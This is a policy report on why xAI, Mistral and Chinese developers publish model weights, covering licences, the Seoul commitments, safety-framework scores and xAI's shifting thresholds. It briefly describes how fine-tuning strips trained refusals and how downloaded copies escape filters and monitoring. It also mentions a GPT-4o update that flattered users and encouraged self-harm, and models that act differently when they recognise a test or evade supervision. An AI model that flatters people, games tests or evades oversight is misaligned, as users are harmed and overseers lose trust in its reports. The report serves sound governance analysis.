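# Open-Weight AI Releases by xAI, Mistral and Chinese Developers, and the Reasons Given for Them

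## What it means to publish a model's weights, and what a release rule would contain

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). Six developers have published the weights of strong language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents: xAI, Elon Musk's American company; Mistral, in France; and the Chinese companies Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). They have mostly not said in detail what would have made them withhold the weights.

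Many AI companies have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how they assess severe risks and what they do when a model reaches a set level of danger. A release criterion is a narrower rule that states in advance what condition a model must meet before the company publishes its weights. The contents of a sensible criterion depend on how publication affects a developer's control over its model.

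### Weights, openness and licences

A model's weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until the output becomes useful. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and anyone who downloads the finished weights gets the result of that spending almost for free.

People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* treats weights as open source only if the developer also releases the code and data information behind them. InfoQ (2024) reported that the data information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most developers withhold their training code and data, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. The distinction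 hardly matters for misuse, which requires only the weights.

The licences vary more than the word "open" suggests. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as the copyright notice stays attached. Apache 2.0 gives much the same freedom, adds an explicit grant of patent rights and requires people to mark the files they change. A "modified MIT" licence is the MIT text plus a condition of the developer's own, for instance that very large commercial users display the model's name. Custom community licences are contracts that a developer writes itself, and they may limit commercial use, forbid certain purposes or bar customers from training rival models. (The choice also has consequences under EU law, which eases some duties for models under free licences.)

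A ban in a licence is weak protection against anyone who means harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's Llama models for military work, which Meta's terms explicitly prohibited. Meta could object, but it could not disable the models.

### What the developer gives up

A developer cannot recall model weights once others have downloaded them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot roll back in the same way. A developer can take down the download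 page, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists as a way to slow the spread, but copies already on other people's machines keep working.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor how people use it. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and cut off state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, those hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, where OpenAI would not have seen them. Filters that check requests and answers are separate from the model, so whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether to use them.

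A model's trained refusals of harmful requests are stored in its weights, so they are included when the weights are published, but further training can remove them. Casper and colleagues report that in tests by outside teams, the best defences against this withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. A customer can also weaken a model's refusals by accident while adapting it for a harmless purpose.

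The same further training, known as fine-tuning, can also add ability. A group with specialist data can make a published model better at one dangerous task, so the developer's own test score may understate what the model can later do.

Cost is some protection, at least for the largest models. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, put the chips needed to run DeepSeek's V3 model locally at $256,000 or more, before servers. Many users therefore rent access from a cloud host, and a host can do some monitoring of its own. The protection is thinner than it looks, though. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out, one well-equipped team can strip the safeguards and put the altered version online, and then nobody else has to do the difficult part. (Z.ai co-wrote that framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise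 that works on AI safety.)

### What everyone else gains

This is a dilemma because open weights are also very useful, including for safety. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, which an API does not provide. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 post by the American AI lab Thinking Machines, gives an example: researchers know how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open models directly.

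Open weights also improve privacy, because a hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone. Solaiman and colleagues add that a local copy stays the same, whereas the company behind an API can change the model without notice. People can also adapt a local copy to a small language or specialist trade that the developer had no reason to support.

Publishing weights also increases competition, because companies that could never afford to train a large model can build on one from the few that can. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count this among the benefits but doubt that it extends to the highly concentrated market for chips and computing power. They also caution that weights without training data support only some kinds of research. Studying how a model picks up its biases, for example, requires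 the data.

### Why a rule for hosted models does not carry over

A hypothetical model completes 40% of the tasks in a test of hacking skill. Its developer first offers it through an API and later publishes the weights. The model and its score stay the same.

| Safeguard | Hosted | Downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Work for every user | Optional for whoever runs the copy |
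| Monitoring for misuse | Works | Gone |
| Usage limits and account bans | Work | Gone |
| Fixes and withdrawal | Reach every user | Reach only users who choose to update |
| Trained refusals | Work, though some prompts get past them | Come with the copy, but users can remove them |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Works | Survives best, though users can supply the missing material |

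The approach in the last row is the most promising. The UK AI Security Institute, with academic and non-profit partners, found that models trained on data with harmful material removed can resist hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training. But Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering did not work, and they leave open whether it can work for hacking, where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap so closely.

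A typical rule, from OpenAI's framework in 2024, barred the company from deploying a model with a "High" risk level unless its safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium". Under this rule, the hosted version in the example could pass because of its filters, monitoring and bans, while the downloaded version, with an identical score, could fail because it loses all three. In the same comment, OpenAI acknowledged that developers of open models may be unable to rely on safeguards outside the model, and said their tests should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it.

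Tse and colleagues conclude that the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add protection or stop, should be lower for published weights. They leave the size of the reduction to "holistic judgment", weighing who could use the model, in what setting, with what abilities, and how well society could absorb the harm. That is reasonable up to a point, but a company could use it to justify almost any decision. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe, since API safeguards also fail. A rule that overestimates those safeguards will exaggerate the difference in risk between hosted and published models.

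### Fixed thresholds and marginal risk

A developer can compare its model with a fixed line or with what is already out there. The second approach rests on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues worked the idea out in 2024 as a six-step assessment:

1. Name the threat and the likely attacker.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
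3. Establish what defences exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could keep up.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The added risk from open models differs sharply by threat. The paper found considerable added risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models made them much easier to produce and defences were poor. It found little for automated searches for software flaws, though that finding dates from February 2024 and models have become far better at hacking since. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies it checked had left steps of the analysis incomplete. By the paper's own account, its method is not a complete framework for release decisions, because it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits.

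Thinking Machines used a relative test for Inkling and Inkling-Small, its two open-weight models. It ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions to comply with harmful requests to see what the models could do without refusals. Those versions performed about as well as existing open models on dangerous tasks, and the company concluded that publishing the models was unlikely to add material risk.

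Judging a new model against those already available makes sense. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding a second one protects few people and denies the public its benefits. But the rule can fail when it is applied repeatedly. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability, and every developer follows the rule "publish if the new model is no more than five points above the best one already available". Successive releases at 53, 56, 59 and 62 would all pass, though a fixed limit of 60 would have stopped the fourth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases can add up to a large one even when each looks acceptable. A relative rule also gives the least careful publisher some control over what others may release, because its release raises the baseline for everyone else.

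The choice of baseline can determine whether a model passes a release test. A new open model may be only slightly more capable than the best hosted model but much more capable than the best downloadable one. Providers can monitor and ban users of a hosted model, but not people running downloaded weights on their own machines. A claim that a release is "no worse than what exists" therefore means little unless the developer says which baseline it used.

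### Releasing in tiers

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose tiers of access as an alternative to publishing everything or nothing. Most models would stay freely downloadable. A model that exceeds defined safety thresholds but has clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank and other medical databases vet applicants. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment where people can use a model without receiving its weights. If no tier is safe enough, the developer would withhold the model.

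Tse and colleagues propose a similar scheme with three zones: full release in green, staged or restricted release in yellow, and suspension in red.

The verified-download tier looks like the weakest part. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, from 2023, as evidence that limits on who may hold the weights are hard to enforce, and a single leak turns a restricted release into a public one. A sandbox avoids that problem because users never receive the weights. A bigger problem is that the proposal depends on thresholds nobody has agreed on. Özcan and colleagues found no common industry standard for deciding when to publish, so one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

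### Five questions for each release

Without a common standard, the practical course is to look at what each developer did and said. Five questions cover most of it.

1. **What did the developer test before publication?** Scores for mathematics and coding say little about help with weapons or cyberattacks. Tests that came after the weights went online could not have informed the decision.

2. **Did the tests assume that users would remove the safeguards?** Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025, among them Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5. Only the one for gpt-oss covered tests of deliberately altered versions. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them, but outsiders had nothing to examine.

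3. **What result would have stopped publication?** This is the release criterion itself, and even fairly open developers are vague about it. Thinking Machines, for all its testing, listed the changes that should pause a release among its unanswered questions and promised a more detailed framework later.

4. **Who decided, and who outside the company saw the evidence?** An outside tester with full access to the weights can check how a modified model behaves. One who sees only the finished report has to take the developer's word for it.

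5. **What reason did the developer give?** OpenAI's 2024 comment lists brand, recruiting and attracting outside developers among the motives for publishing weights, and Özcan and colleagues add the hope of boosting demand for a company's other products. Those motives apply to every model a company makes, so they cannot explain why a particular one was safe to publish.

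## The Seoul commitments and the signatories that publish weights

The voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the closest thing AI companies have to a common standard. At a summit they co-hosted in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the commitments, including xAI, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month and a final version in August. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026.

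### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four contain the main procedure. A company sets thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable", explains how it chose them and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It assesses each frontier model before deployment, considering what the model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards hold up against foreseeable misuse. It may go ahead only if the risk remaining after those safeguards is below the threshold. If no safeguard can get the risk that low, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

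Suppose a company decides not to accept a model that could guide someone with basic scientific training through making a known pathogen, then finds in testing that its new model can do this. The company trains the model to refuse, adds filters and monitoring, and tests again. It can release the model if the safeguards hold, but has to stop if they keep failing.

The companies choose their own thresholds. They agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. They also agreed to report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where reporting would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. They may change their approach if they explain why. There are no penalties, and nobody is responsible for checking compliance.

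### Whether "deploy" includes publishing weights

The commitments do not define "deploy". They mention model weights twice, both times as "unreleased model weights" that companies should protect with good security. No clause deals separately with weights that a company deliberately releases.

In the commitments, "deploy" should be read to include publishing a model's weights. A company could argue that deploying a model means running it as a service, so that whoever downloads the weights does the deploying. But that reading would let a company decide that a model was too dangerous to host under its own supervision, then publish it for anyone to run without supervision. The promises also cover models as well as "systems", which suggests something wider than finished products. And publishing weights was already common among the signatories, so if "deploy" excluded it, the central promise would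 hardly have applied to much of what they released. Meta had its Llama models, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had Falcon, and Google and Microsoft had small open-weight models alongside the larger ones they hosted.

On the broader reading, a company that has cleared a model for hosting would have to assess it again before publishing the weights, because the threshold applies to the risk that remains after safeguards, and monitoring and account bans would no longer count. The commitments don't state this explicitly. They allow thresholds that depend on "deployment contexts", so a company's framework could set a separate threshold for downloadable weights, but they don't require one.

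The fifth paragraph of the Seoul commitments is hard to apply to published weights. In it, companies agreed to keep monitoring whether their safeguards were adequate and to find more "as needed" to keep risks below the thresholds. A developer can do this for a model it hosts, but not for copies that other people have already downloaded.

The definition of frontier AI may leave a bigger gap than the missing definition of "deploy". The promises apply only to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A developer whose open-weight model is some months behind the leaders could say that the promises never applied to it, however dangerous the model is. The text also does not specify whether a model is judged by the date it was first offered or the date its weights were published. xAI publishes older Grok models after newer ones have replaced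 them, so a model may have been at the frontier on the first date and behind it on the second.

### Who signed and who did not

The original sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. MiniMax makes large language models and chatbots that play characters, and it has also published weights. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open models. As of June 2026, the UK government's official page (2024) listed no further signatories.

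Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three of the world's most important publishers of open weights, are not among the signatories. Their absence does not prove that they rejected the commitments. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, though only Zhipu signed at the summit. In December 2024, DeepSeek signed a similar set of Chinese commitments, which, unlike the Seoul ones, includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects.

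The table shows where the main publishers of open weights stand.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Own safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Signed May 2024 | Draft February 2025, final version August 2025 |
| Mistral | Signed May 2024 | None by June 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Signed May 2024 | None by June 2026 |
| MiniMax | Signed February 2025 | None by December 2025 |
| 01.AI | Signed February 2025 | None by December 2025 |
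| Alibaba | Did not sign | None by June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | None by June 2026 |
| Moonshot | Did not sign | Not among the twelve that METR counted in December 2025 |

### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks the frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The March edition (METR, 2025) lists the same twelve. So the Paris deadline produced a burst of publication, but no new companies joined the list in the next nine months.

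That leaves eight of the twenty signatories. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. At least five of these six publish weights. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Among the late signers, Nvidia and Magic had frameworks by March 2025, but MiniMax and 01.AI still had none in December.

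A newer assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades nine AI companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found no published safety framework at Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, so it is not neutral, but checking whether a document exists leaves little room for bias. Z.ai confirmed the finding in the institute's survey, where it chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". Mistral did not return the survey.

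By then the two companies were about sixteen months late. Z.ai helped write the proposal by Tse and colleagues for managing the risks of open-weight models, so it has clearly thought about the problem. But that proposal is for the whole field and does not by itself commit Z.ai to doing anything specific with its next GLM model.

xAI got there slowly. It released a draft in February 2025 and gave itself until 10 May to finish. The watchdog group The Midas Project noticed when the date passed with nothing published, as Çelebi wrote in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025). The final version is dated 20 August.

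### What the frameworks contain about weights

METR sorts the contents of the twelve frameworks into nine common elements. One is "model weight security", which means preventing unauthorised people from getting the weights, and eleven of the twelve frameworks include it. None of the nine elements is a rule for deciding when to publish weights. This is roughly what one would expect from policies developed mostly around hosted models, whose developers keep the weights secret.

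A framework can treat open-weight and hosted models differently. As a safety test, OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to excel at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had not done the same with GPT-5.5, a hosted model, because it does not release that model's weights. OpenAI said its framework makes this difference explicit. A developer that publishes weights could adopt this existing approach.

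xAI's framework has capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, but METR's comparison does not list it among the frameworks with conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, or a timetable for evaluations. The lack of a testing commitment is awkward for a company that publishes weights, because someone with a downloaded copy and plenty of time may find abilities that insufficient testing missed.

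### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, gives a more detailed assessment. It scores all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are divided into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment (reducing the risks) and governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for exemplary coverage. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

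The scores are low. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues admit that the standard is aspirational, since nuclear power had decades to develop its practices and AI companies have had a few years. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%, so the low marks are not all due to an impossible test. (SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which the paper discloses.)

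xAI scored 16%, level with Nvidia in eighth place. Its marks were uneven:

| Group of criteria | xAI | Median of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 22% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 21% |
| Governance | 16% | 20% |

xAI did better than most at describing how things could go wrong. Only Meta scored higher for explaining the steps by which a model might contribute to a disaster. On treating risks, xAI had the lowest score of all. That is the group that covers safeguards, and a company planning to publish weights needs to know exactly which safeguards it is relying on, since it is about to lose several of them.

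The assessment's main findings do not cover whether companies should publish weights. Its criteria define "containment" as security against theft or against a model copying itself out, and their examples of deployment safeguards include filters and usage monitoring. A framework could therefore earn marks for protections that no longer apply once the weights are downloaded. The scores are a fair guide to how specific a company's promises are, but a weaker guide to whether its open-weight releases are safe.

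One finding relevant to release decisions is that several companies measure the risk of their models relative to what competitors have released. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry over time. The same problem makes marginal risk an unreliable rule when developers apply it to one release after another.

### Whether a published framework changes anything

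There is a good case that signing the Seoul commitments changes very little. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft framework's specific capability thresholds in tests of hacking ability, and that the final framework in August no longer had those thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI that ties a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment, although METR counts the company among those with conditions for halting deployment. Given this disagreement, any rule xAI has for halting deployment is probably not a firm one.

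Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have better frameworks, but according to the institute, all four have also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers gave xAI a D for safety frameworks and Z.ai, which has no framework, a D-minus.

Still, outsiders know about most of these failures because the companies put their commitments in writing. The Midas Project could catch xAI missing a deadline because xAI had announced it. People could compare the draft with the final version and see that the thresholds were gone. A framework can also gain legal force later. A California law requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is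 still unclear what would count as a violation.

I find the reply convincing as far as it goes, but it leads to an unfair comparison. Critics can fault xAI for each promise it breaks. They can fault Mistral and Z.ai only for breaking the promise to publish, because the two companies never set thresholds they could cross. They cannot fault Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot even for missing the Paris deadline. A company that cares mainly about avoiding embarrassment would do best to put no commitments in writing. The Midas Project (2025) listed xAI, Meta and Mistral among the signatories that had not kept every part of the Seoul promise, but xAI and Meta had at least published commitments it could assess.

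The evidence is mixed on whether developers that publish weights are more open in general. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, the five developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight that keep their weights closed, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all came in the bottom half. Published weights also leave out information that a framework could provide. Anyone with enough hardware can download a GLM model and test how much it helps with hacking, but the weights don't show what test result would have made Z.ai withhold it.

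## xAI: publishing older Grok models

xAI has published the weights of two of its Grok language models, and Musk has promised a third. It also has a safety framework, which makes it possible to compare its releases with its written rules. They have very little to do with each other. In practice xAI seems to follow an unwritten rule that a model can go public once it is old. (The company became a subsidiary of SpaceX in February 2026 and now trades as SpaceXSI, though its June 2026 framework still uses the name xAI.)

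### Two sets of weights and a pledge

xAI published Grok-1 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence on 17 March 2024, six days after Musk promised it on the social network X.

The second release came in August 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes Musk's post announcing it as Grok 2.5, "our best model last year". The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face, the main download site for AI models, as Grok 2. xAI's download page, *Grok 2*, describes a model the company trained and used in 2024. The files take up about 500 GB, and the model needs eight graphics processors with more than 40 GB of memory each, which is manageable for a company but too much for most individuals.

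The page has instructions for running the model but nothing about safety tests. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how much developers disclose, found no training data, training code or paper for Grok 2. Before publishing the model, xAI may have checked whether it helps with weapons or hacking, but outsiders have no results to look at.

Few people seem to have wanted the model. At one point its page showed 7,813 downloads in the previous month, a tiny fraction of the figure for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

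In the same August post, Musk pledged to open Grok 3 "in about 6 months", or around February 2026. That month, when someone on X asked about making Grok 3 openly available, Musk answered "Yes". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) described this answer as fulfilling the pledge, but Musk had only repeated it. The weights had still not appeared by early December 2026, about ten months after the target date. They may still be released, since Grok 2 was also slow to appear. Musk promised it in February 2025 for "the coming months", and it was released six months later.

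xAI did publish something in July 2026, which is easy to confuse with a model release. Grok Build is a coding agent, a program that runs in a terminal and sends a programmer's requests to a Grok model. xAI put its code online under Apache 2.0, but the models behind it stayed on the company's servers. The release followed a privacy row. In a test reported in Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), the program needed 192 KB of a user's code and uploaded 5.1 GB of it, including the project's history. Musk promised to delete the data and to open the code so that people could trust the product. Willison (2026), a software developer who examined the code, found remnants of the upload feature, apparently disabled.

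xAI stopped the uploads by changing a setting on its own servers, and the change reached every user. It would have no such switch for a downloaded Grok 3.

### The Grok 2 licence

xAI did not use Apache 2.0 again for Grok 2. It wrote its own terms, and the version of xAI's *Community License Agreement* (2025) from November 2025 allows research and non-commercial use freely. Businesses may use the model if they follow xAI's acceptable use policy. Users may fine-tune Grok 2 itself, but they may not use the model or its outputs to train any other general-purpose model. An AI engineer whom Deccan Chronicle quoted called the licence "custom with some anti-competitive terms".

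The licence's ban on training with outputs is also badly drafted, because under a later clause the agreement places no restrictions on any use of outputs. A company that wanted to train a rival model on Grok 2's answers could cite that clause in its defence.

xAI makes the user responsible for "appropriate safety measures, including filters and human oversight". xAI can also revoke the licence, and anyone who breaks its terms must delete every copy. xAI could enforce deletion against a known business with a public product, but not against an anonymous user.

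### Does age make a model safe to publish?

xAI's release record fits TechBriefly's account less well than it first appears to. TechBriefly says xAI publishes its previous generation of Grok models once the newer one has stabilised.

| Model | First offered | Successor reached users | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | May 2024 (Grok-1.5) | March 2024 |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | February 2025 (Grok 3) | August 2025 |
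| Grok 3 | February 2025 | July 2025 (Grok 4) | Not by early December 2026 |

xAI published Grok-1's weights while it was still the company's current model, and announced Grok-1.5 twelve days later. Grok 3 has had a successor since July 2025, but xAI has retired it without publishing its weights. Only Grok 2 clearly fits the pattern of publishing a model after it has been replaced, so the practice is closer to a habit of Musk's than a binding company rule.

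Suppose xAI did adopt it as a rule, though. Would it be a good one?

A model's age is a fair guide to the danger of releasing it when other developers keep publishing stronger models, because the old model then adds little to what people can already download. That was probably true of Grok 2. According to Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months*, the Chinese models Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were already the leading open models in August 2025, so anyone who wanted a capable model to misuse had better options than a Grok from 2024. Hosting a model for a year before releasing it also gives the developer time to learn how people abuse it, if the developer monitors for abuse.

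Grok 2 was a fairly safe release because its competitors were strong, not because xAI waited to publish it. A model does not become less capable as it ages, and it may become more useful to an attacker as people learn how to fine-tune it and build better tools around it. A company whose model was far enough ahead of other open-weight models could wait a year and still publish the most dangerous downloadable model in the world.

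The rule also gets weaker as releases speed up. xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. If a model becomes publishable as soon as a newer one replaces it, Grok 4.5 qualified after five weeks. A fixed delay of, say, a year would prevent this, but it still wouldn't account for how much abilities grow between generations. Musk said the computing power behind Grok 3 was ten times that behind Grok 2, so publishing Grok 3 could be a much bigger step than publishing Grok 2 was, even after the same wait.

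xAI could easily improve on age as the criterion for publishing a model. Before publishing Grok 3, it could test a copy with refusals removed, as Thinking Machines did with its models, and also require the scores to stay within a fixed limit. The delay before publication leaves plenty of time for this.

Nothing in the public record suggests that safety is why xAI waits. Musk gave no reason for the delay in his August 2025 post, as quoted in the press, and none of the four versions of xAI's framework mentions a delay. Reporters looked for other motives. Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, presented the release as a challenge to China's lead in open models. Deccan Chronicle noted that OpenAI had released its own open-weight models earlier that month.

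The most likely reason for the delay is commercial, although xAI has not confirmed it. A company loses little revenue by giving away a model its customers no longer use, and a ban on using it to train competing models protects its remaining value.

### Four versions of the framework

xAI has published a draft framework and three later versions. None contains a rule for deciding when to publish weights.

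| Version | Numerical limits | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Eleven example figures | Only a plan to stop thieves taking Grok |
| August 2025 | Two: one for honesty, one for biology and chemistry | Only protection of "critical model information" from theft |
| December 2025 | The same two | Encryption and access controls |
| June 2026 | None | Encryption and access controls |

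The draft is the most interesting of the four for open weights, though xAI probably did not intend it that way. xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* listed six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill, each with an example limit. For four of them it also gave the scores of existing AI models:

| Test | Example limit for Grok | Score of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical laboratory questions) | 15% | 35.4% (best models, January 2025) |
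| WMDP-Bio (multiple-choice questions related to bioweapons) | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 35% (leading model, 2024) |
| WMDP-Cyber (multiple-choice questions on hacking) | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) |

Every limit is below a score that some existing model had already reached. Limits this low make sense if xAI meant to test Grok with its safeguards switched on, because a model that knows the answer but refuses to give it gets a low score. If the limits applied to raw ability, any competitive new model would fail. xAI wrote that safeguards were adequate only if Grok stayed within the limits.

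This would have been strict for a downloadable model, because a user can train the refusals away, and the score then rises to reflect the knowledge still in the model. xAI would have had to withhold the weights of any Grok with as much knowledge of these subjects as GPT-4, unless it removed that knowledge from the model.

But the draft never applied to a release. xAI limited it to "future models not currently in development". In a training-data disclosure attached to the December 2025 framework, the company said Grok 4's training began in about September 2024, five months before the draft. The first model on its list to begin training after the draft is Grok 4.1, which came out in November 2025, when the August version was already in place. So when Stelling and colleagues observed that Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds, xAI could have correctly answered that the draft did not cover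 Grok 4 and that the figures were only examples, though neither point is reassuring.

One clause in the draft comes close to addressing the publication of weights. In it, xAI considered it conceivable that the benefits of a particular "type of release", a term that covers publishing weights, might outweigh the risks on a given test, for instance if a model with hacking skills would help defenders more than attackers. The clause allows xAI to go ahead despite a bad score, but no matching clause requires a better score for a riskier type of release. The August and December versions kept a similar passage, with an example about release to "certain trusted parties", whereas published weights are available to anyone.

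### The August 2025 limits

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August, only days before the Grok 2 weights appeared. It dropped ten of the draft's eleven example figures. The one that survived became a condition for deployment: a model must have a "dishonesty rate" of less than one in two on a test called MASK.

MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Under xAI's rule, a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases when pressured would pass.

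That limit is very loose, although the test is designed to provoke lies, so a model that fails half of it would not lie in half of its ordinary conversations. A bigger problem is that the test has little to do with the disasters the framework addresses. xAI used the limit as its only numerical criterion for loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. But a model could be honest on MASK and still be very good at evading supervision. xAI also warned in the same document that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

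The limit means even less for a published model. xAI uses a system prompt, an instruction that the host places before every conversation, to tell Grok not to deceive people. If xAI runs MASK with that prompt, the score may not apply to downloaded copies, because people who run them can leave the prompt out.

The other August limit is better because it at least concerns weapons. xAI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on a set of benign and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and required the model to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted ones. But the test measures whether the system refuses, and the framework relies partly on separate filters to make it refuse. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters and remove its refusals, so a model that answers 4% of the restricted questions on xAI's servers could answer far more of them elsewhere.

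xAI exempted no older models from these criteria, and it described the framework as covering "development, deployment, and release". On a plain reading, Grok 2 had to meet both limits. The download page contains no score for either.

xAI does not explain in any version of the framework why it chose a MASK limit of one in two. In August the company said it planned to add thresholds based on other tests. It repeated the statement in December without having added any, and in June 2026 it removed the existing thresholds. If the removal was a response to critics of the MASK limit, it did not give them the better number they wanted.

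### California's law and the December version

The December 2025 version was very probably a response to SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish a framework. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) declares that it complies with the law and is dated 30 December, two days before the law took effect. xAI also changed the title from "Risk Management Framework" to something closer to the law's wording, and copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. That definition sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In August, xAI had focused on events with more than 100 deaths or the same amount of damage.

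The law led to few other substantive changes. xAI added periodic audits and a review of catastrophic risks before a model is widely used inside the company. It left both August limits unchanged. It also mentioned model weights for the first time, as something to encrypt.

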